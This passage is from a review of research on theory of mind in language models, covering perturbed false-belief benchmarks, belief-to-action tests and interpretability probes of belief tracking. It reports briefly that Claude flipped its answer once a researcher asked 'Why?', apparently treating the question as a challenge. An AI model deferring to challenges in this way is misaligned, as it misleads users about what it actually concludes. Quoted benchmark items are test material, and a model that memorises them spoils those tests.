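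The results still count against two simple explanations. GPT-4 overrode the label once it was told what Anna recognised, so it can't have been merely repeating the answer to the classic story. It also had some problem other than not knowing what transparent plastic is, because spelling out the physical fact made no difference. Keller and Eisenmann write that spelling out what a story implies about the world removes many errors on Ullman's stories, but in this experiment the large gain came from saying what Anna had taken in. Pi and colleagues say the step from looking to recognising is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. If so, GPT-4's failure was partly a failure of theory of mind, even though it could reason correctly from what Anna knew once the story stated it.

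### Ten kinds of perturbation

SCALPEL examined one type of change closely. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) compared ten types, five based on Ullman's and five new. They wrote seven scenarios, each with a classic version and up to ten altered ones, and asked 16 questions about each version, 1,088 in all. Some questions tested whether the model could identify what was actually true in the story or what a better-informed character would believe.

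The researchers tested six models released in 2023 and 2024 whose weights anyone can download: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Mixtral 8x7B, Yi 34B and DBRX. Each model answered once directly and once after writing down what the character believed at the end of each sentence of the story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the main questions about the character's belief. Llama 3 was the most accurate overall.

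| Version of the story | Six models, direct | Six models, with steps | Llama 3, direct | Llama 3, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 67 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| The character can see into the container | 39 | 44 | 43 | 57 |
| Objects are on containers, not in them | 33 | 24 | 20 | 40 |
| The character can't understand the label | 35 | 27 | 25 | 38 |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 46 | 50 | 43 | 43 |
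| The question is about another character | 72 | 77 | 93 | 93 |
| The object changes by itself | 56 | 44 | 50 | 50 |
| The story includes irrelevant details | 67 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| The character relies on what usually happens | 51 | 52 | 67 | 92 |
| A known liar describes the contents | 36 | 61 | 67 | 75 |
| Someone's likes or feelings hint at the contents | 38 | 26 | 50 | 57 |

In an example of the last kind, Esther finds a gift box from her parents with a card saying they are sure she will like it. She has told them that she enjoys chocolate truffles and no other sweets, not even licorice. The box contains licorice, but when Esther shakes it she can tell only that it holds small pieces, so she should believe it contains truffles. In an example of an object that changes by itself, Charlie buys green mangos that later ripen and turn red, but he doesn't know that mangos do this.

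Adding irrelevant details or asking about another character didn't lower the average score for direct answers, though GPT-3.5 had done very badly with the second change. These models therefore didn't fail just because a story differed from the classic version. They did worst when the answer depended on what the character could see or read, whom the character could trust, or what someone's preferences implied.

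No model got more than half of the belief questions right in every one of the ten altered classes. When they answered with written steps, Llama 3 and DBRX got at least half right in seven classes. Across all 16 questions per story, the changes lowered scores for direct answers by only about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in the main belief questions, not in following the stories generally.

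The written steps raised the average on the classic stories from 67% to 90%, but raised the average across the ten altered classes only from 47% to 48%. The steps helped most when a known liar described the contents and hurt most when the object changed by itself or the answer depended on someone's preferences.

Nickel and colleagues suggest that a detail given early, such as that a character can't read, may lose its influence as the model writes out more steps. This fits the lower scores on unreadable labels but fits less well with the gain on the stories about liars, where the model also has to keep track of a fact about a character while it works through the rest of the story.

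Llama 3's score on these questions didn't fall in any class when it wrote out the steps. The drops came from the other five models, perhaps partly because the format required them to state the character's belief after every sentence. The researchers left out reasoning models because they couldn't make those models write their steps in this form, so the results are poor evidence about what happens when a reasoning model decides for itself what to write.

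The percentages are also based on few questions, at most 14 per model in each class. Llama 3 correctly answered 6 of 14 questions about transparent containers when it answered directly, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 67%. The study included no human participants, so the results can't show which of the ten perturbations people would also find hard.

Nickel and colleagues also checked each written step against a list of acceptable ones. Models gave correct final answers more often when their steps were correct, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.58. The researchers infer that the models mostly relied on their written steps and failed because those steps were wrong. But a difficult story could produce both a wrong step and a wrong answer without one causing the other. Mixtral's accuracy rose even when its steps were incorrect, so the format helped that model in a way that didn't depend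 on sound reasoning.

### Reasoning models on the altered stories

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), Ian de Haan, Peter van der Putten and Max van Duijn tested newer models on small story changes like Ullman's. Ullman's stories were public and could have been in the models' training data, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. In one, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label. The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude, which they ran with and without reasoning. A model had to give the correct answer and a sound explanation to get full marks.

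With reasoning on, Claude got full marks on five of the seven perturbations for which the paper gives scores. These were the see-through box, the character who can't read, the trusted friend, the label the character wrote himself, and the phone call about the move. Without reasoning, it got 70% of the marks on the same five. GPT-5 also did well on them, except on one question about Jake, who can't read. He comes to a road sign for the town he wants to reach, and the model has to say which way he will turn. GPT-5 got no marks for this question, though the story gives Jake no reason to turn either way.

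De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable. As support, they cite research which found that reinforcement learning helps a model find answers more efficiently on problems the underlying model could already solve. They think the earlier models often could solve the altered stories but were easily distracted by unusual wording. They propose testing this directly by having the underlying model try each problem many times and checking whether it ever finds the answer, but they didn't run this test.

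De Haan and colleagues base part of their case on an answer from Claude without reasoning. Claude first answered that the label on Jake's box would override his memory of putting the toys inside. When the researchers asked "Why?", it reversed its answer and explained that Jake had written the label himself and knew it was wrong. They treat this as a sign that the model had the ability but didn't use it reliably. But Claude began its second answer with "You're right to question this!", so it seems to have treated the question as a challenge. With only two likely answers, a model that changes its answer when challenged will often switch to the right one. Claude's sound explanation is better evidence for the researchers' view than the switch itself.

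None of the models solved the other two perturbations, both in stories about a moved object. In one, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves it on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. GPT-5 got half marks on the first story, and no other model got any marks on either. The older models that Nickel and colleagues tested also scored low on these changes, averaging 44% and 24% when they wrote out their steps.

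De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader needs to picture the room to notice that Adu would see the flower when he walked in. Claude's summary of its reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. Claude called the chest story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower. The wording may also have contributed. In the shoe-box story, which Claude solved, the model is told that you can see what is inside, while in the flower stories it has to work out that the flower is visible. In Ullman's version with the cat on the basket, John at least looks around the room. De Haan and colleagues left that detail out, so a reader could reasonably think that Adu would first turn to the chest. They used only one story for each perturbation and didn't test people on them, which makes it hard to judge how serious these two failures are.

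### When more reasoning lowers a score

Written-out reasoning had already lowered a score on a social test before Nickel and colleagues' study. In 2023, Shapira and colleagues gave models questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. GPT-4 got 79% right when it chose an option directly and 72% when it reasoned first. Two older GPT models improved by 2 and 8 percentage points when they reasoned first.

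Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published a clearer case in 2025, in benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce. The test uses reworded Sally–Anne-style stories and scores false-belief and true-belief questions separately. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o1 have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

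| Model and effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, medium | 96.0 | 45.5 | 70.8 |
| o1, high | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini came close to a perfect score on false beliefs, but its average score didn't improve because it increasingly attributed false beliefs to characters who knew the facts, the error that true-belief controls are designed to detect. Reporting only the false-belief score would have made this look like a large improvement. In o1, by contrast, more reasoning raised the true-belief score and left the false-belief score almost unchanged. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, showed the opposite bias to o3-mini, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones.

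Reasoning helped more clearly on FANToM, a test about conversations in which some characters miss part of what is said. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. GPT-4o did so for 11% of the conversations, DeepSeek R1 for 38% and an early version of o1 for 44%. This scoring favours consistent models, so the results fit de Haan and colleagues' view of what reasoning adds. But o3-mini never scored above 2%, so reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency either.

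### Old failures and current ones

Newer models mostly no longer fail the story about Sam's transparent bag. *A T-o-M test*, an informal forum post, reports that Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, answered Ullman's original prompt with "popcorn", while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 still answered "chocolate". Claude might have seen the prompt in training, as it had been public for a year. Training exposure is less likely to explain why later reasoning models succeeded on de Haan and colleagues' new stories. Those models' answers also mostly reflected that a trusted friend's word outweighs a label, and that people know what they put in a box themselves.

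The 2025 models still failed when they had to infer that a character would see where a moved object was. Some reasoning models also still attributed false beliefs to characters who knew the facts. GPT-5, the newest model in these comparisons, dates from August 2025, so its successors may no longer make these mistakes.

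## Whether a correct belief answer carries over to predicting and influencing action

Ben predicted that Ana would avoid her manager at the party because she believed he had singled her out for dismissal. To predict this, Ben also had to assume something about what she wanted. If she wanted an apology, the same belief might lead her to approach him.

Psychologists therefore often describe theory of mind as a causal model in which beliefs and desires together produce actions. Someone who has such a model can also use it to infer beliefs and desires from actions. If Ben sees Ana chatting happily with the manager, he has reason to think she doesn't blame the manager after all, or that she wants something from him. A false-belief test covers only a small part of this, because the story already includes the character's desire (Maxi wants his chocolate).

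### Testing GPT-4o for a causal model

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that having a theory of mind means having a single set of principles that both predicts and explains behaviour. They set three requirements for crediting a language model with one, whether or not its principles are the ones people use. Its predictions should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically (coherence). The same principles should apply in different settings (abstractness). If the model infers a belief or desire from an action, it should also predict that action from the same belief or desire (consistency).

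The researchers tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the first test, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what each container held, what Jason believed it held and which fruit he liked, then asked which container he would open. They ran all 243 combinations and treated the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket" as its prediction. They compared these predictions with those of a rule-based model of human reasoning, in which Jason weighs what he expects to get against the effort of walking, and with those of simpler versions that leave out his beliefs, his desires or that effort.

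GPT-4o agreed most closely with the full model, which Muchovej and colleagues take as a sign of coherence. But the test is easy, because always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does, which is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire. In some cases GPT-4o correctly answered that Jason would cross the room, so it wasn't just giving the more common answer.

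The second test sets the same choices at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is action, romance or both. GPT-4o's answers still agreed best with the full model, but less closely than before. The researchers also asked it to infer what the character believed or wanted from what he did. They then checked whether its answers about fruit predicted its answers about films.

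| GPT-4o's task | Correlation between the two settings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Infer the beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Infer the desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Infer beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of minds, though its belief inferences may come close. They compare its fragility with that of earlier models on Ullman's altered stories.

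Some differences between GPT-4o's answers could be reasonable, however, because the two settings aren't quite equivalent. Jason has no reason to walk past a mixed box, since he can take an apple and leave the oranges. But he can't watch only the action in an action-romance, so if he dislikes romance, he might sensibly wait for a pure action film. The correlations also use probabilities, so small differences in confidence between answers that agree may account for part of the shortfall.

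The consistency test compares GPT-4o's inferences with its own predictions. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds only apples, and GPT-4o predicts a 90% chance that he goes to the basket if he dislikes apples and a 10% chance if he likes them. If the two desires were equally likely beforehand and he goes to the basket, GPT-4o should infer a 90% probability that he dislikes apples (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1)). A strict version of the test used this calculation, Bayes' rule. A more lenient version only required GPT-4o to predict the observed action when given the belief or desire it had inferred.

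GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both versions in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues say its predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences, but that is a stronger claim than saying they agree imperfectly, since imperfect agreement can still be substantial. They expect other models to perform similarly, but tested only GPT-4o.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, May 2026), a test covering a wider range of models, gives some support to the worry about consistency. In one example, Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but it gets wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. The researchers had models list every relevant belief in 895 stories. The best model scored 61.6% on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. Models struggled most to work out which character had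 access to which facts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists after the researchers checked its work against human annotations of 21 other stories. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect disagreement about which beliefs to list.

### From knowledge to behaviour to judgement

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that can say what a character knows also use that to predict and judge the character's actions. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. A model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The 1,147 stories cover ten kinds of everyday situation in which someone lacks information, such as buying second-hand goods. The researchers later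 added GPT-5 to the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models; guessing would give 50%.

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
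| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The judgement scores are mostly far below 50%, so the models weren't guessing. GPT-4o called the character's action unreasonable in about 85% of the stories, even though it nearly always recognised that the character didn't know about the problem. In another story, Emily's toolbox contains a venomous snake, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o answered from the facts in the story, predicting that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control because the snake was dangerous.

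But the high scores in the first column are weaker evidence than they look, because SimpleToM has no true-belief controls. A model that always answered that the character didn't know would score 100%. The wording may also have lowered the judgement scores. Every version the researchers list says the character did one thing "and not" the other. Saying that Mary paid and did not report the mouldy chips could suggest that she knew about them. Gu and colleagues tried several wordings on three models and never got above 30%, but all of those wordings still mentioned the action Mary didn't take.

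Changes to the prompt made a large difference, as these percentages show:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminder of the model's own answer about what the character knows | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
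| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
| Both the reminder and the instruction about awareness | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

These models could therefore usually work out how a character's ignorance would affect their behaviour, but often didn't unless the prompt drew attention to that ignorance. More general instructions helped much less, and Gu and colleagues take this need for specific prompting as a sign that the models' ability is fragile. Reasoning for longer hardly raised o1's scores above those at its usual setting. At its high effort setting, it scored 60.2% on behaviour and 33.3% on judgement.

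GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, especially on judgement, but worse than the older o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 on both behaviour and judgement, so newer models haven't steadily closed the gap on this test.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict others' behaviour or the beliefs behind it, while functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to theirs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mismatch between the two a "knowing-doing gap".

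Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by the percentage of correct predictions. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward the best possible play would have earned minus the reward the player earned. In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chooses at random has an average regret of 1 per round.

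Mixtral 8x7B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.7% of the time. Playing the winning reply to each prediction would have given it a regret of only 0.05 per round, but its actual regret was 0.54. Llama 2 70B without instruction tuning predicted just as well and played about as badly as a random player, with a regret of 0.97. Even when the researchers told Llama 3 70B what the opponent's next move would be, its regret was 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that had to learn from the results of each round.

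The one reasoning model in the study, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, showed the opposite pattern. Its regret was only 0.07 against the same kind of opponent, but it predicted just 63.7% of the moves. It did much worse, with a regret of 0.91, when the opponent responded to its moves. GPT-5 later coped with more sophisticated opponents in Sohail and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games.

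An opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs to track, and the simple program that outplayed most of the language models has no model of minds. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what a player achieves, regardless of how, while Muchovej and colleagues require a causal model. A system could therefore meet one definition but not the other, and good play in these games is not evidence that a model reasons about beliefs. The games do show that a model's correct predictions can have little influence on what it does.

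### Acting to change what someone believes

If Ben wanted to change Ana's belief about why she lost her job, he would have to work out what could persuade her otherwise, such as seeing the announcement about the department, and then arrange for that to happen.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of planning with a game in which players had to work out what another party believed and wanted, then persuade that party to act differently. People scored 11% higher than o1-preview. When players already knew the other party's preferences, o1-preview did better than people, so its main difficulty seems to have been finding out what the other party wanted, rather than planning with that information. Moore and colleagues suggest that people know to ask because they have an implicit causal model of others.

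*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can influence characters' beliefs without talking to them. A model receives a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, and can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, it could let him see the machine there, send him out and then move it. Some tasks combine up to three goals or involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goals come true and asked the model about the beliefs and facts in it. To pass this part, a model had to answer every question correctly.

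The percentages below come from the 440 tasks with at least one false belief.

| Model | Passed the questions | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

Opus, Sonnet and Gemini were much better at answering questions than at acting. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but its answers only weakly predicted which tasks it could carry out. It brought about the intended beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had passed and in 73% of those whose questions it had failed. Slater and colleagues suggest that models trained to act as agents may do better on a task when they have to act.

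All the models, like people, did better when the goals involved only true beliefs. The researchers find this encouraging because it suggests that models may be worse at deceptive tasks, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. Real people are unlikely to behave like the characters in this environment, who do whatever the model tells them and never act on their own.

GPT-5 succeeded here but scored 64.4% on behaviour in SimpleToM, possibly because Slater and colleagues' prompt states which beliefs matter, while Mary's story doesn't mention what she knows. This explanation would fit the effect of reminders in SimpleToM, and o1-preview's good planning once it knew the other party's preferences. It doesn't explain why Llama 3 played poorly even when it knew its opponent's next move, so older models may also have had trouble choosing an action.

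### Comparisons with people

People don't always act on what they know about others either. Gu and colleagues cite the psychologist Ian Apperly, who distinguishes working out someone's perspective from storing it and using it. He discusses a laboratory task in which participants make many errors involving objects that another person, the "director", can't see. Failing to act on such knowledge therefore doesn't alone show that a language model lacks theory of mind.

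This objection weakens Muchovej and colleagues' conclusion the most. Their "human" comparison is the rule-based model, and they report no answers from people. They avoid using people as the standard because a language model could have a theory of mind unlike ours. But they expect a language model's answers to agree with each other almost perfectly, and people's answers might not do so across hundreds of questions about fruit and films. If people fell short, they would also lack a theory of mind by this standard. Riemer and colleagues' main comparison is with a simple program, which has the same limitation.

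SimpleToM also tested people, who answered 150 questions about 50 of the stories. Their accuracy fell much less than the models' between the question about knowledge and the other two. The selection of stories favoured people, because Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid, about a third of the 3,600 written by models. But this doesn't explain why a model that correctly answers that Mary is unaware of the mould would predict that she will report it.

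Moore and colleagues also tested people, as did Slater and colleagues, who had 40 participants complete 15 tasks each. On false-belief tasks, Slater's participants did better than every model except GPT-5, though not significantly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is only approximate because the participants used a click-and-drag display while the models worked with text, and because the participants had to pass two simple tasks to enter the study.

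Slater and colleagues also report that people's pass rates varied less than GPT-5's across five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. The standard deviation was about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1 for people. With 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of almost 4 points at GPT-5's overall pass rate, so GPT-5's larger variation is weak evidence that its ability depends on the setting.

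## What belief tracking looks like inside the models

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it arrives at them, so some researchers have looked inside the network for activity that represents a character's beliefs and tried altering it. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights anyone can download, so most of this work uses smaller and older models than GPT-5.

### Reading beliefs with a linear probe

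A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates some property from the activations. To train one, researchers run the model on many stories for which they know the right label, record the activations, and fit a weight to each one. The probe's estimate is p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The researchers then test the probe on stories it wasn't trained on.

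A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. The probe may also have detected something that is only correlated with the property. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues checked for this with control tasks and concluded that their probes' results were not due to spurious correlations. They also found that larger and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs better.

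In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In one of the study's stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The model reads the story and then a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." For each attention head, the researchers trained one probe to tell whether the statement is true as far as Noor knows, and another to tell whether it is true according to the whole story.

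In Mistral, the best attention head indicated what the reader knows with 98% accuracy and what Noor believes with 78%, where guessing would give 50%. Many heads indicated the facts, but most were no better than chance on Noor's belief. DeepSeek's activations also reflected the facts better than the belief. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar belief-sensitive heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as well as text.

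The 78% is more impressive than it looks. Whether the statement is true for Noor depends on the combination of which milk it names and whether she saw the swap, and neither clue helps alone. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it couldn't have combined the clues this way unless Mistral had already done so.

Yet when the researchers asked Mistral what characters like Noor believed, it answered only 33% of the false-belief questions correctly, while the best belief probe was right on 76% of the false-belief items. The questions had a different format from the statements, but the gap suggests that Mistral often failed to use information in its activations about what the character believed.

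### Altering the activations

Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of selected heads while the models answered, using a direction taken from a probe's weights. One such direction raises the probability the probe gives to a statement being true for the character. For comparison, they also used random directions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about what characters believed. "Both" is the percentage of stories for which a model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

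| Direction of the change | Mistral, true belief | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, true belief | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| True for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| False in fact | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| True for the character and false in fact | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

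The combined direction doubled Mistral's false-belief score, while random changes had almost no effect on it. DeepSeek's false-belief score also rose a lot, but its score for getting both versions right hardly changed.

The right answers to the two versions of a story are opposites, so a model that gets exactly one right has usually given the same answer to both, whatever the character saw. The table implies that Mistral did this for about 66% of stories before the change and 35% after it, while DeepSeek's share rose from 46% to 61%. The change therefore made Mistral's answers depend more on what the character saw, but mostly made DeepSeek more likely to attribute false beliefs in both versions. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as improved theory-of-mind reasoning, which fits Mistral much better than DeepSeek.

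The direction found with the belief questions also had some effect on other tasks. When the researchers applied it while Mistral predicted what characters would do, the share of stories it got right in both versions rose from 26% to 33%. On a separate set of Sally–Anne-style stories, Mistral's false-belief score rose from 64% to 71%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed at about 57.5%, so the change hadn't simply made it a better model.

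### From the story to the answer

Steering a model shows that a direction affects its answers, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that process in Llama 3 70B and repeats the analysis in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, so the evidence isn't confined to very small models.

One study gave a model short stories, including one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen it. The researchers used activation patching, in which they run a model on two texts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts.

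Suppose the right answer is "coffee", the second drink in the story. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so its right answer is "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied the final token's activations from the second story into the model's run on the first, using a late layer, the model answered "tea". When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story.

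"Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions, but it makes sense if the activations at that stage represent "the first drink mentioned" and the model has not yet retrieved the word itself. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story and stores the labels together. To answer a question, it uses the labels of the character and container to find the matching drink. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model takes a further step to bring in what Carla did.

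However, the stories are easier than a false-belief test because nobody in them is mistaken. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. The prompt also explains that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. The researchers report that the mechanism also appears in the set of stories that includes Noor's, where characters do hold false beliefs. They analysed only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the mechanism doesn't explain the models' mistakes.

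### One slot and two switches

If a story contains a belief that conflicts with a fact, the model also has to keep the two apart. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for where this happens in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

In the main test, a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers randomised the order of the two sentences so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. They searched the activations for eight dimensions, out of several thousand, that change the answer when copied from one run to another.

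One such part, which Steele and colleagues call the value slot, controls which colour the model names. A slot found with questions about Anna's belief also affected answers about reality, at 87% to 95% of its usual strength. If the slot marked a colour as believed, it should have affected only answers about her belief, so it holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

In one of the Qwen models, the part of the activations that controlled the colour didn't distinguish between the sentence about Anna's belief and the one about reality. A linear probe could still identify perfectly, from the activations at a colour word, which sentence the word came from, so the probe result alone would have suggested otherwise.

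The distinction between belief and reality turned up at the last token of the question. The researchers took activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object, in a different colour. They copied a small part of these activations into the last token of a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model then named the colour that Anna believed the cup to be, every time. It should have named the other object's colour if the copied part carried a colour. A matching part from a text about reality switched answers from the believed colour to the real one. Each part had little effect when the researchers used it to make the opposite change, so the model seems to have two separate switches, which the paper calls routers.

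Copying a pattern into a model can also change its answer through a path the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, the researchers removed each switch from the model's ordinary processing without copying anything in. In OLMo-2, removing the belief switch lowered accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality switch lowered accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the model relies on the switches.

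One control failed in the Qwen models, though. Copying the belief switch into a question that was already about belief should have left the answer unchanged, but sometimes disrupted it. The researchers attribute this to slight differences between the copied activations and those the model normally produces. They may well be right, but the disruption still means that the copied part does something besides switching. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a more general caution that patching shows what contributes to an answer in one set-up but doesn't reveal a model's whole method.

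The switch experiments also used beliefs that the text states outright. To study inferred beliefs, the researchers wrote stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. In 99% of cases, changing whom Carol saw changed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer about which colour she believed the cup was. The model stored the inferred colour in largely the same slot as a stated one. It is a reasonable guess that the model then uses the same switches, but the experiments didn't test this.

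### Size and nested beliefs

On the stories about Carol, the three models with about 3 billion parameters did badly or relied on the order of events, while three with 7 billion answered well in either order. Four worked examples in the prompt raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 87% regardless of order, so part of what it had lacked was a cue rather than an ability that appears only at the larger size. Worked examples didn't help with the conflict between Anna's belief and reality, where the small model learned to answer by the order of the sentences.

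Some of the mechanisms for tracking beliefs may already exist in smaller models. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" that help separate a stated belief from world knowledge in Pythia-1B, which has only 1 billion parameters. In that work, the model learned the facts in training, whereas in Steele's test the facts are in the text.

Steele and colleagues also tested nested beliefs. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model completes "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 9% right without instruction tuning and 94% with it. But the untuned model reached nearly 100% when the prompt split the problem into two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks he believes. Like PaLM's low score on true-or-false questions, the untuned model's 9% reflects how the researchers asked the question more than what the model could work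 out.

Inside the tuned model, the slot for Ben's belief and the slot for Anna's belief about Ben's belief were nearly interchangeable, and the researchers conclude that the model reuses one slot for both. *Beyond Belief Nesting*, a study from October 2026, counts a nested question as solvable by a shortcut if the right answer is also the answer to a simpler question, such as what the innermost character believes. Steele's item has such a shortcut, because a model that ignored "Anna thinks" and reported Ben's belief would also answer "blue". Such a model might use the same slot for both beliefs simply because it was answering the same question each time.

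A different test avoids the problem by giving the nested belief its own colour. Only one model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, could handle this test, and in that model the nested belief had a separate switch from the ordinary one. This is better evidence that the model treats the two differently, but Steele and colleagues present it as preliminary.

### How much word statistics explain

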